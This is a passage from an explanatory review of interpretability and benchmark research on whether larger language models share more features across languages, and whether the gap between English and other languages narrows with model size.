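The share of all-shared neurons is about 30 times the 0.3% in Chen and colleagues' paper, mainly because a neuron only has to be active on one question here, while theirs had to be important on 1,000 sentences. Almost no neuron stayed in the same group for every question, so a fixed list of "shared neurons" is doubtful except for the few that are always needed.

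Wang and colleagues repeated the count for BLOOMZ models with 0.56, 1, 3 and 7.1 billion parameters and found no identifiable pattern with size. The only difference they mention is that the largest model had more inactive neurons in its upper layers. They warn that the range of sizes may be too small to give a reliable answer. The range is thirteenfold, though, which is wider than Llama-2's. Comparing BLOOM with BLOOMZ suggested that instruction tuning raises the proportion of all-shared neurons, so even models of the same size can differ in how much they share between languages.

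### Sparse autoencoders at several sizes

Counting features instead of neurons requires a sparse autoencoder for every model, which few research groups can afford to train. Google DeepMind released a set for its Gemma 2 models, *Gemma Scope* (2024), with more than 30 million features in total. It covers every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models and selected layers of the 27-billion-parameter one. Gemma Scope 2 covers Gemma 3.

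Researchers have mostly used these tools to check that a finding holds in more than one model. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) mainly studies Llama 3.2 1B and uses the two smaller Gemma 2 models to test whether its findings generalize. The dictionaries had 65,000 features per layer for the smaller Gemma model and 131,000 for the larger, and were trained mostly on English text. A difference in how much the two Gemma models share between languages would therefore be hard to attribute to the models themselves.

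Comparing families doesn't help much either. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 93.3% of Chinese neurons in Llama-3.1-8B also serve other languages, compared with 83.4% in Qwen3-4B. The larger model shares more, but the two models were trained on different mixes of data. The language also makes more difference than the model here, since the proportion for Japanese in Llama-3.1-8B is only 60.0%. Chinese neurons are most often shared with Japanese and Vietnamese, so a shared neuron may serve only a few related or neighbouring languages.

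The closest open counterpart to Anthropic's experiment is *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026). Karne used Gemma Scope 2 to study Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters on 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian is written in both Latin and Cyrillic, so he could change the script without changing the words. He also paired each sentence with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length.

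He recorded the features active on the last token of each text and calculated their IoU. These are the averages over all layers of the largest model:

| Texts compared | What differs | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian in Latin and Cyrillic script | Script | 0.73 |
| English sentence and English paraphrase | Wording | 0.63 |
| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | Language | 0.50 |
| English sentence and Russian paraphrase | Script, language and wording | 0.39 |
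| English sentence and unrelated Russian one | Everything, including meaning | 0.13 |

The last two rows are the clearest evidence for language-independent features, because the English sentence and the Russian paraphrase share only their meaning. Their IoU reached 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. At layer 31, a text activated about 22 features, so an IoU of 0.39 would mean that the two texts share 12 or 13 of them, compared with about 5 for unrelated sentences.

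Karne found the same structure at 1 and 12 billion parameters as in the largest model. Changing the script had less effect than changing the language, and the overlap due to meaning was well above the overlap between unrelated sentences, which was nearly identical in all three models. He used the smaller models to check that his result isn't specific to one size, and he doesn't claim that overlap grows. He shows their results as curves and gives no averages to compare with the 0.39. A large increase with size would probably have been noticeable, but a moderate one might not have been.

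Karne's design avoids some of the problems in Anthropic's comparison, because all three models come from one family and all three dictionaries have 16,384 features per layer. Equal dictionary sizes may not make the comparison fair, though, since the same number of features has to cover much more in the 27-billion-parameter model. When Karne gave that model a dictionary 16 times as large, the overlap fell at every layer. If the smaller dictionary is too coarse, it makes the largest model look more multilingual than it is. That would tend to make overlap appear to grow with model size, so the lack of any obvious growth is more informative.

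The absolute overlap values depend heavily on the autoencoders used. In Llama-3.1-8B, with autoencoders trained differently by another team, the overlap between the two Serbian scripts was 0.48 instead of 0.73. A comparison between a Gemma model and a Llama model could easily show a gap this large even if both models treat languages the same way.

Karne's data also include the paraphrase comparison missing from Anthropic's. In the largest model, the English–Russian overlap is 0.39 and the English–English overlap is 0.63, a ratio of 0.62. If the ratio rises with model size, that would suggest that larger models connect languages better, and not only that they grasp meaning better. Karne has released his sentences and code, so other researchers can calculate the ratio for the two smaller models.

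## Is size the cause, or are training data and training length?

A large model has usually seen more text than a small one and learned more from it, so any of these differences could explain a difference in sharing. Size alone might even reduce sharing. According to the capacity argument from the early work on mBERT, models share representations across languages to save space. If capacity were the only factor, sharing would fall as models grow, so any increase needs another explanation.

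Sharing concepts across languages may be hard to learn. Before a model can use one pattern for "small" and "小", it has to learn from text alone that the two words play the same role. A small model may never learn this for Chinese and may instead rely on surface patterns, such as which characters tend to follow each other. If larger models share more because they learn meaning better, anything else that improves learning would also increase sharing.

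Larger models also tend to be trained on more text in less common languages. A common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens per parameter, which means 140 billion tokens for a 7-billion-parameter model and 1.4 trillion for a 70-billion-parameter model. A language that makes up 0.1% of the text would then have 140 million tokens in the smaller model's training data and 1.4 billion in the larger model's. This extra text can't explain differences between the three Llama-2 models, which were trained on the same text, but it could explain Anthropic's result.

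A more general explanation is that all capable models move towards the same way of representing the world.

### Convergence between models

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They compared models by which items each represents as similar. For every item in a test set, they found its nearest neighbours in each of two models and calculated the proportion the models shared. If the models share 4 of 10 nearest neighbours on average, the score is 0.4.

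Among 78 vision models, those that did well on many tasks had more similar representations than those that did badly. Language models that were better at predicting text also agreed more with vision models when tested on Wikipedia pictures and their captions. But the agreement scores reached only 0.16, meaning that a language model and a vision model shared fewer than two in ten of an item's nearest neighbours. The study leaves open whether the rest is noise or a real difference.

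They give three reasons why convergence might increase with scale:

- Each additional task rules out some representations, so a model that has to do many things has fewer to choose from.
- If there is a best representation, a larger model is more likely to be able to get close to it.
- Neural networks tend to find simple solutions, and this tendency may be stronger in larger networks.

The last reason is the most relevant to languages. One pattern for smallness plus a language marker is simpler than a separate pattern for every language. If larger networks are more strongly biased toward simple solutions, they would share more across languages even though they have room for separate patterns. The capacity argument predicts the opposite. Huh and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and did not test it on languages within one model.

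Their mathematical argument also leaves a gap between convergence and sharing. They consider an idealised model that learns a vector f for each observation, such that

⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ] + c

Here ⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ is the inner product of the vectors for a and b, P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together, P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities, and c is a constant. If French and English texts were perfect one-to-one descriptions of the same events, "chat" and "lait" would occur together exactly as often as "cat" and "milk", and the French inner products would equal the English ones.

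However, the formula determines only the inner products. Rotating all the French vectors by the same R leaves these products unchanged, since ⟨Rf(a), Rf(b)⟩ = ⟨f(a), f(b)⟩. A model could therefore represent French and English with vectors that form the same shape but point in different directions, with no features in common. The hypothesis predicts the kind of similarity that Peng and Søgaard measured after fitting a rotation. It predicts shared features only with an added assumption, such as the preference for simplicity.

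Words in real languages don't match one-to-one. For example, English "know" covers both German "wissen" and "kennen". Huh and colleagues accept that their argument holds strictly only if each kind of data carries the same information. Consistent with this condition, more detailed captions led to better agreement between language and vision models in a small test.

The evidence for convergence has also weakened since 2024. Gröger and colleagues (2026) found that similarity scores can rise just because models are larger, a critique summarised in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026). They randomly re-paired the data to estimate how high each score would be by chance, then corrected for it. After the correction, three measures of overall similarity largely stopped rising with model size, but measures based on nearest neighbours still rose. Larger models' representations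 are more alike in which items are close to each other, but not in how close those items are. A comparison of languages at several model sizes needs the same correction, which Anthropic's baseline of unrelated paragraphs could provide.

### Sharing in very small models

In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues deliberately varied the training data. They trained nine models from scratch on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. The larger models follow the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They have 12 layers and 177.6 million parameters, about 1/400 as many as the largest Llama-2. More than half of these parameters are in the table that turns tokens into latents. The smaller models have 4 layers and 68.5 million parameters.

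Each design has four versions, trained on 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% English, with the rest split equally among the other four languages. The ninth model has the larger design and was trained on equal amounts of the other four languages and no English. The researchers built the tokeniser from equal amounts of all five languages to avoid favouring English.

They then trained cross-layer transcoders on balanced text and scored how multilingual each feature is. For each feature, they took the 100 text sequences that activate it most and calculated the entropy of its activity across languages, as Tang and colleagues did for neurons. They divided the entropy by log 5, so the score runs from 0 for a feature that responds to one language to 1 for a feature that responds equally to all five. They then averaged the scores in each layer, giving more weight to features that are active more often.

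In the 12-layer models, the average score is low in the early layers, rises sharply towards the middle and falls again before the output. The pattern was the same in all four mixtures, in Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, and in the model without English, where the score peaked in layers 5 and 6. Shared middle layers therefore don't require English or any other dominant language. This favours the view that a lean towards English comes from the training text. A few models of similar design, all trained to predict the next token, are too little evidence to call the shared space "a fundamental architectural property", as Harrasse and colleagues do.

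Sharing already appears in models with fewer than 200 million parameters, so it doesn't emerge only at large scale, though the amount may grow with size. The curves in this paper show where in a model the shared features are, but they aren't a good measure of the total amount of sharing, because the score depends on the dictionary as well as the model. For the 12-layer models, the dictionary has only 24,576 features per layer to cover five languages. The researchers note that some features that mostly detect one token also respond to unrelated ones, probably because there are so few features.

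The 4-layer models had similar scores in all layers, with no rise and fall. The researchers suggest that a model needs a minimum size for this rise and fall to develop. But their small models were also trained on 1.37 billion tokens of simple stories instead of 3.55 billion tokens of web text. Depth may matter more than the number of parameters, since four layers leave little room for separate stages of reading words, working with meaning and choosing words in the output language.

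### How much the mixture matters

The experiment is also relevant to the idea that larger models share more representations across languages because they see more text in each language. The 12-layer model saw about 89 million tokens of Arabic when its training data was 90% English, and 710 million when it was 20% English. This eightfold difference didn't change the overall pattern across layers.

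The language mix of the training data did make a difference on individual prompts. The researchers asked for the opposite of "men" in all five languages. In the models trained on 90% English, the attribution graph for Arabic lacked a group of features for men and women that was present in most of the other languages. The group appeared in Arabic when English made up 50% or less of the mix. When the researchers added it to the 90% model's latents, the model gave the right answer in Arabic. The model already had the concept, but the Arabic prompt didn't activate it. With more Arabic text, a model can connect Arabic to features it already uses for other languages, and a count of shared features would rise without any change in size.

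The last layers differ by language and contain a few features that are active on 50–100% of the tokens in one language. When the researchers set one language's features to zero and added another's, words in the second language moved much higher in the model's ranking. They usually had to change other features as well to get exactly the right word.

They also report that the overlap between features specific to English and those specific to another language rises from 77% at 20% English to 84% at 90%. If correct, this would show that more English makes the languages share more features. But the figures can't come from the definition in the paper, which counts a feature as specific to a language if at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language. Under that definition, a feature could be specific to both English and French only if exactly half of its sequences were in each,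 so the overlap should be close to zero.

Some evidence suggests that training on unequal amounts of each language can encourage sharing between them. *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (2024) trained models on English and cloned versions of English with a separate vocabulary, much like Dufter and Schütze's Fake-English. With equal amounts of each, what a model learned in one language helped little in another. With unequal amounts, models did better than models trained on one language, and their representations of the languages were more closely aligned. The link between alignment and performance was less clear for English and French. Still, a difference in the mixture of training text could also be mistaken for an effect of size.

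### One BLOOM model during training

Longer training can increase sharing even if the model's size doesn't change. The developers of BLOOM released checkpoints, which are copies of their models saved at various points in training. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) uses them to follow a BLOOM model with about a billion parameters. It labels three of the checkpoints 6B, 55B and 341B, which count the tokens the model had seen, not its parameters.

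A separate sparse autoencoder for each checkpoint would give three dictionaries that are hard to compare, as with Anthropic's two models. The researchers therefore used a crosscoder, which has one dictionary for all the checkpoints. It takes the middle-layer latent x that each checkpoint c produces for the same token and calculates

f = ReLU( Σ E_c x_c + b )

x̂_c = D_c f + b_c

The list f contains the strengths of 16,384 features. ReLU sets negative values to zero, E_c and D_c are matrices learned for each checkpoint, b and b_c are constants, and x̂_c is the reconstructed latent.

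To find out when the model relies on a feature, they used grammar tests in which it should prefer a correct verb form to a wrong one, such as "the boys run" to "the boys runs". At each of three checkpoints, they estimated how much the model's preference for the correct form would drop without the feature, then divided each effect by the sum of the three. A feature with effects of 3, 1 and 1 gets scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so it mattered most at the first checkpoint.

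| Feature | Languages in which it responds | 6B | 55B | 341B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main verb of a sentence | English | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Words for "boss" | English, French, Hindi, Portuguese, Spanish | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Relative pronouns such as "who" | Arabic, English, French, Portuguese, Spanish | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Names | Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Portuguese, Spanish | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.64 |

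The researchers conclude that features for single languages merge into cross-language ones as training goes on. The English verb feature and the feature for names fit this well, but the feature for relative pronouns mattered just as much at 6 billion tokens as at the end, so languages shared some grammar features early. "Merge" is also an interpretation, because the scores show that some features lose influence while others gain it, not that one turned into another. The researchers labelled the features by hand and looked at only the ten most influential per checkpoint.

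They also counted how many of the ten most influential features for number agreement pairs of languages shared. Between 6 and 55 billion training tokens, this overlap fell slightly for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese. By 341 billion it was much higher, although accuracy on the test had hardly changed since 55 billion. Arabic and Hindi shared fewer features with the other languages, and most of those Hindi shared were for punctuation and brackets.

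A model of fixed size shared more of its representations between some languages when it was trained on six times as much text. Two models with the same test accuracy can also differ in how much they share across languages, so comparing models of equal accuracy doesn't rule out an effect of training length.

### Several sizes, the same text

BLOOM also offers a cleaner test of size, because its developers trained the different sizes on the same text (about 341 billion tokens) with the same tokeniser. In *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training*, Wang, Minervini and Ponti (2024) used the versions with 560 million, 1.1 billion and 1.7 billion parameters. Like Stańczak's team, they measured how much the 50 neurons that best predict a grammatical category in one language overlap with those in another.

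The smallest model had the highest overlap during most of its training, which fits the capacity argument. Only the largest model's overlap grew steadily. Overlap fell almost to zero at one checkpoint of each of the two smaller models, where both also did worse in English. The researchers suspect that small models are more likely to pass through bad states, and that sharing may grow with scale only above some threshold. They also mention that an error in saving the checkpoints could have caused the drops.

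As with XLM-R, the smaller model has more overlap by chance, 4.9% with 1,024 numbers per latent compared with 2.4% for the largest model, which has 2,048. The difference is small, but the overlap for some categories is only 7 or 8%, so correcting for chance could matter.

Zeng, Han and colleagues (2024) found growth in *Converging to a Lingua Franca*, with five sizes of BLOOM from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters. They had each model read 100 Bible verses in several languages, averaged the activity of every feed-forward neuron over each verse, and calculated

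alignment = average similarity of the same verse in two languages − average similarity of different verses in two languages

They report that alignment increases with model size and with training, and that Llama-2 gave similar results. Subtracting the similarity of different verses removes much of the overlap unrelated to meaning. The choice of text is still a weakness, because the Bible is among the most widely translated and quoted books, and larger models memorise more of their training text. A large model may have memorised a verse in both French and Chinese, which would produce more alignment than a new sentence would.

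In a third study of the same family, Wang, Haddow and colleagues found no pattern with model size in BLOOMZ. The three studies measured different things. Zeng's team averaged activity over whole verses, so their result depends mostly on content, as Anthropic's does. Of the other two studies, one looked at grammatical categories and the other at the neurons active on the last token of a question. Perhaps even small models learn to share basic grammar across languages, and larger ones also learn to share content. That would reconcile the results, but nobody has tested both kinds of sharing on the same models.

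### An experiment to separate the causes

The BLOOM comparison holds the training text constant, but not how well the models have learned it. A larger model usually reaches a lower loss (a measure of how badly it predicts the next token) on the same text, and usually needs less text to reach the same loss. An experiment therefore can't vary size alone, and needs to compare both models trained on the same text and models with the same loss.

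Researchers could train models of four or five sizes with one recipe, on the same text in the same order, and save many checkpoints. They would then measure sharing in the finished models and again at the checkpoint where each larger model had the same loss as the finished smallest one. With invented numbers for two of the sizes, the results might look like this:

| Model | Tokens seen | Loss | Sharing if only learning matters | Sharing if size itself adds to it | Sharing if small models economise |
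|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, finished | 300 billion | 2.4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Large, at the same loss | 80 billion | 2.4 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Large, finished | 300 billion | 2.1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The finished models give the same result in all three cases, which differ only in the row with matched loss. Anthropic's comparison corresponds to the first and last rows, but its two models may not have been trained on the same text.

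The models' losses should match in each language, because overall loss depends mostly on English. A large model could equal a small one overall and still be worse at Chinese, so for English–Chinese sharing it would make sense to match the loss on Chinese text. A second set of models, all the same size, could be trained on the same English text but different amounts of Chinese, to test whether more text in a language is enough to increase sharing. Each model would also need several training runs from different random starting points, since a single run can have sudden drops like those in the small BLOOM models.

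Researchers could measure sharing by the overlap between translated paragraphs, with the same checks on baseline, paraphrases and dictionary size that Anthropic's comparison needs. They should also add a measure that doesn't use a dictionary, such as Zeng's, on text too recent for the models to have memorised.

Such an experiment is feasible at small sizes. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) report training a cross-layer transcoder for Llama-3.2-1B, with 65,536 features per layer, in 17 hours on one machine with eight H100 processors. Much of the comparison wouldn't require new models, because BLOOM's checkpoints are public for several sizes. Researchers would first have to check them for duplicates, because Wang, Minervini and Ponti found three pairs of supposedly different checkpoints that were the same.

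## Do larger models narrow the gap between English and other languages?

If larger models share more of their concepts between languages, their answers should depend less on the language of the question. A skill learnt mostly from English text would also be available in Hindi. Researchers can test this without looking inside a model by giving it the same tasks in several languages and comparing the scores. In 2026, three teams ran this test on models of several sizes. One found that English kept its lead, one could not tell whether the gap narrowed, and one found that it narrowed for languages with little text online but not for languages that differ a lot from English.

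### An agent on a simulated phone

Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026), in *OMNILINGUALGAIA2*, translated GAIA2, an English test for AI agents, into ten languages. Each task gives the agent a request and a simulated phone with apps such as email and a calendar. A program then checks the agent's actions against those the task requires, and a language model judges any text the agent wrote. All seven agents in the main test did better in English. When a task counted as solved if one of three attempts succeeded, English's lead ranged from 8.8 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 18.4 for Qwen-3.6-35B-A3B.

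To see the effect of size, the researchers ran four versions of the older Qwen-3.5 on 640 tasks per language. Three of them are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. The table gives the percentage of tasks they solved, with the models in order of their average score:

| Total parameters (billions) | Active per token (billions) | English | Mean of ten other languages | Lead of English (points) |
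|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 3 | 17.8% | 9.7% | 8.1 |
| 122 | 10 | 19.7% | 12.2% | 7.5 |
| 27 | 27 | 27.5% | 17.1% | 10.4 |
| 397 | 17 | 31.6% | 18.8% | 12.7 |

Caciolai and colleagues conclude that the gap doesn't close as models grow, but widens. The evidence that it doesn't close is good, but the evidence that it widens depends on how the models are ordered. Ordered by total parameters, English leads by 10.4, 8.1, 7.5 and 12.7 points, which is not a steady rise, and ordering by active parameters doesn't give one either. Chance also affects these leads, since an English score based on 640 tasks has a standard error of 1.5 to 1.8 points.

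For Claude Opus 4.7, the researchers traced 55% of the gap to mistakes by the agent and the rest to causes outside the model, with 35% due to faulty translations and 10% to the checking process. Faulty translations can make the gap grow as models improve, because a weak model would have failed many of those tasks anyway. The researchers estimate that translation made 6.4% of task-language combinations unsolvable. If those tasks were otherwise typical, a model that solves 17.8% of tasks in English would lose about 1.1 percentage points to them, and one that solves 31.6% would lose about 2.0. That difference would explain a little under one point of the gap's increase from 8.1 to 12.7.

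### Points, proportions and odds

From the weakest model (first row of the table) to the strongest (last row), the gap between English and the average of the other languages grew from 8.1 to 12.7 percentage points but shrank from 45% to 40% of the English score. The English score rose by 13.8 points, or 78%, while the average of the other languages rose by only 9.1 points but almost doubled.

Even the relative improvement isn't steady, since the four models solved 55, 62, 62 and 60 tasks in other languages per 100 in English. A third way to compare the scores is by their odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

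odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [q / (1 − q)]

The odds ratio between the English score and the average score in the other languages is 2.0 for the weakest model, 1.8 for the next two and 2.0 for the strongest, so by this measure the gap has no trend. Odds are useful for comparing strong and weak models because they treat successes and failures alike. A gap in percentage points has to be small when both scores are near 0% or both are near 100%, however well the model knows the languages.

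Some earlier reports of progress used relative measures. *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022) introduced MGSM, the school mathematics test that Chen and colleagues also used, and found that models become able to solve its problems as they get larger. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) cite that paper for the finding that transfer from English to other languages improves with size in relative terms, and cite *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* by Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025) for a similar result. Barua and colleagues found that larger models did clearly better when they read a question in another language and reasoned in English. The models lagged behind when they also had to reason in the other language, especially on tasks that need many steps.

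### Exam questions in 91 languages

*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) collects more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions, mostly from exams, in 91 languages. GPT-5.5 translated each question into English so the researchers could compare a model's accuracy on the original and the translation. They tested 24 models. To study the effect of size, they used only open-weight models and questions whose answers don't depend on the region, such as questions about physics or mathematics. Otherwise, a model might fail a question in Hausa because it lacks a fact about Nigeria rather than because it is worse at Hausa.

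They then fitted a regression, which in simplified form is

log odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁s + β₂c + β₃sc + adjustments

where s is the logarithm of the number of parameters, measured from the average, and c is 1 for the original language and 0 for English. The adjustments allow for differences between model families, languages and questions. β₁ was 0.430, so larger models did better. β₂ was −0.371, so models of average size did worse in the original language than in English. β₃ shows whether the gap narrows with size. It was 0.079, with a credible interval (the range of values the data make plausible) from −0.214 to 0.447.

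Romanou and colleagues correctly conclude that there is no reliable evidence of narrowing, but the regression is also too imprecise to show that the gap stays the same. If the logarithm is natural, the estimate of 0.079 means that a model with ten times the parameters would have about half the gap. At one end of the interval, the gap would more than double, and at the other, the larger model would do better in the original language than in English.

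The scores themselves suggest some narrowing. These are the leads of English on the same kind of question, calculated from the published accuracies:

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Lead of English (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4, 12, 27 | 9.2, 6.2, 4.0 |
| Qwen 3 | 8, 14, 32 | 9.6, 8.7, 7.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8, 70 | 16.3, 10.1 |
| Aya Expanse | 8, 32 | 16.5, 13.0 |
| Apertus | 8, 70 | 9.2, 9.2 |

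The lead shrank in four of the five families, including when measured by odds. Apertus is the exception, but its largest model was hardly better than its smallest in either language. The regression also included much smaller models, down to 0.27 billion parameters. These may guess on many four-option questions in both languages, which would give them a small gap and hide a narrowing among larger models.

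Translation errors exaggerate the lead of English in OMNILINGUALGAIA2, where they lower the scores in other languages, but can hide it in INCLUDE-2.0, where they lower the English scores. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, scored 81.1% on the original INCLUDE-2.0 questions and 75.5% on the English versions. It's unclear how much of the difference comes from the translations, which people did not fully check.

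### School mathematics in 15 languages

Enevoldsen and colleagues created 100 templates for school mathematics problems in each of 15 languages. Native speakers translated the templates with help from language models. The researchers generated 20 versions of each template with different names and numbers, which makes memorised answers less useful. They then tested families of open-weight models, none of them mixture-of-experts models, and fitted a regression on 768 combinations of model and language.

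One study separated two reasons why a language might be hard for a model. The first is its resource level, measured by the number of its pages in Common Crawl, a large web archive. The second is its distance from English, based on 103 grammatical features such as word order. An increase of one standard deviation in resources raised the log odds of a correct answer by 0.77 for a model of average size, but by only 0.50 for a model one standard deviation larger. Larger models therefore depended less on how much text a language has. But size didn't measurably change the effect of distance from English (interaction = 0.02, p = 0.32).

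The study by Enevoldsen and colleagues is the best evidence that larger models narrow part of the gap, because it covers many models and separates the effect of how much text a language has from the effect of its distance from English. It also helps explain why Qwen-3.5 did worst in Hindi and Japanese at every size. Japanese has a lot of text online but differs from English in grammar and script, so the narrowing that the study found would not help it much. However, distance from English is closely correlated with the number of tokens a language needs for the same text (r = 0.8), so the lasting disadvantage may come from how models split text into tokens rather than from grammar.

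The remaining gap can be large. The team estimates that a model with 32 billion parameters solves these problems in Marathi about as well as one with 10 billion does in English.

### How sharing and a gap can coexist

Better shared concepts can raise scores in all languages without bringing them closer together. Suppose that a model solves a task in another language only if it could solve it in English and loses nothing when reading or writing the other language. The strongest Qwen-3.5 model solves almost twice as many English tasks as the weakest, which could come from better shared concepts. Of the tasks it solves in English, the strongest model also solves 60% in another language, compared with 55% for the weakest. Improving shared concepts alone would leave this percentage unchanged and widen the gap in points between English and the other language.

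Small losses also add up over a long task. If a model is 2% less likely to succeed at each step in Turkish than in English, its success rate in Turkish is about 82% of its English rate after 10 steps and 60% after 25. This could be why the gap persists in the agent tasks and why Barua and colleagues found a larger gap in long reasoning. If so, a model could share nearly all of its concepts between languages and still have a large gap on long tasks.

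The losses may occur in the first and last layers, where Anthropic found little overlap at either size and where models trained on different language mixtures also had language-specific features. If so, growth in the shared middle layers would not repair them. Behavioural tests give this explanation some support. In languages other than English, three of the agents in Caciolai and colleagues' test made more mistakes in the number of actions they took and the text they wrote, but their mistakes with quantities and categories hardly changed. This suggests that the reasoning in between was mostly intact.

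Linguists who inspected the agents' mistakes found that translating a request into Chinese, Japanese or Indonesian often removed cues that English gives through articles and plural endings, so some information may be missing before the model reads the request. In English, "delete the email" refers to one message, but a translation that doesn't mark singular or plural may not make this clear, and an agent that deletes several gets no credit.

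Some of the losses occur after a model has read the question. Enevoldsen and colleagues checked whether the models' solutions contained the right starting numbers, the right intermediate results and the right final answer. The effect of resource level on the log odds grew from 0.32 to 0.45 to 0.77 over these stages. Mistakes carry forward, so we would expect the effect to grow even if every mistake began with reading. Some of the loss at the final stage had little to do with mathematics, since models gave their answer in the requested format 94.5% of the time in German and 77.1% in Marathi.

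Another possibility is that text in other languages activates the shared features less strongly or less often, as with the Arabic prompt in Harrasse and colleagues' model trained on 90% English. More training in the language should help in such cases, even if the model doesn't grow. *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (2026) reports a result that fits this. The researchers fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on comparable reasoning examples in six languages. Swahili was roughly 18% behind French, German, Spanish and Chinese with about 100 million tokens of examples, and 7% behind with about 10 billion.

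Those four languages stayed 4.5–6% behind English however many examples the model was given. Anthropic's overlap measure doesn't account for how strongly a feature is active, so it would not detect weak activation.

### Swapping features between languages

A feature can also be active in two languages but have different effects in each. Likewise, models can write similar reasoning in different languages without reaching similar verdicts. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 open-weight models on moral dilemmas in six languages, using judgments from native speakers of each. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement with these judgments was 0.75 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Yet the written reasoning of one of the best models followed a similar course in all six languages and was mostly utilitarian in five of them. Some of the difference in agreement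 may come from the dilemmas or from disagreement among the native speakers.

Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this inside five small models. Each model attempted the 250 MGSM problems in each of English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. Bogdanov and Huang kept only the problems that a model got right in all six languages with a usable written solution. They trained sparse autoencoders on the latents from these solutions, with at most 128 features active on each token. For each pair of languages, they then counted how many of the 128 were active in both on the same problem, at the same number of tokens before the end of the reasoning.

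| Model | Parameters (billions) | Problems kept | Features shared between two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 | 137 | 87–96% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 | 151 | from 11–15% up to 50–62% in deeper layers |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 | 202 | about the same as Qwen3-1.7B |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 | 63 | 1–17% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 | 60 | 4–6% |

These percentages are higher than the corresponding IoU would be. They also come only from the layers where the languages were most alike, so they aren't averages for whole models.

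To find out whether the shared features do the same work, they replaced their strengths in, say, the French run with those from the Chinese run and let the model continue. They compared the probabilities of the next token before and after the swap using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ p log(p / q)

where p is a token's probability before the swap and q its probability after. It is 0 if nothing changes. They subtracted the effect of a swap within one language and divided by the number of shared features. A low value means that the features are nearly interchangeable.

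The shared features carried information about the problem. Values from the same problem in another language disturbed the output less than values from a different problem in 86% of comparisons, and less than random values in 93%.

Bogdanov and Huang also trained a second kind of autoencoder, using an objective that rewarded similar features for the same problem in both languages. This increased the overlap between languages at nearly every layer of every model, but the features became more interchangeable only in some models. The disturbance per shared feature fell in all 25 layers tested in the two Qwen models, in 7 of 17 in Llama and in none of the 16 in Gemma, which already had the most sharing. A higher overlap therefore doesn't show that features have the same effect in both languages.

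The study can't show that such differences cause the gap, because the researchers excluded every problem that a model got wrong in any of the six languages. Counting tokens back from the end is also a rough way to match two texts. A position 100 tokens before the end may fall on a multiplication in French and on the concluding sentence in Chinese, and the same feature would then differ in strength because the content differs. Gemma's overlap of about 90% may come partly from features that are active on almost any text, since the researchers report no baseline for unrelated problems. One could extend the experiment to problems that a model solves in English but not in Russian, and set the shared features in the Russian run to their English strengths. If this often corrected the answer, weak activation would be a likely cause of the gap.

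The two Qwen3 models are the only pair in the study from the same family and generation. The larger one, with more than twice the parameters, was more reliable across languages. It gave correct, usable solutions in all six languages to 202 problems, compared with 151 for the smaller one. The proportion of features shared between languages was nearly the same in both.

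## What does the trend tell us about frontier models?

Frontier models are the most capable models of their time, and their developers usually keep the weights private. Most researchers therefore study smaller open models and have to guess how far their results apply. If larger models share more of their representations between languages, four conclusions seem to follow. Results from small models would understate how abstract frontier models are. Larger models would be easier to interpret. Tools built on English text would work in other languages. The shared fraction would keep rising with size, up to frontier models.

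### Do small models understate how abstract frontier models are?

If sharing grows with size, and frontier models are much larger than the models whose internals most researchers can study, then someone who finds separate features for "small" and "小" in a one-billion-parameter model shouldn't expect a current Claude model to have them too.

Larger models probably still have language-specific features in their first and last layers, because even a very abstract model has to read Chinese characters and write Chinese words. In both of Anthropic's models, these layers had little overlap between languages. *LangFIR* removed the two strongest features specific to a language from Llama 3.1 8B, one layer at a time. The model got worse at predicting text in that language but hardly changed in others, and the effect was generally largest in later layers. Removing the English features made almost no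 difference, perhaps because the model mixes what is specific to English with its general concepts.

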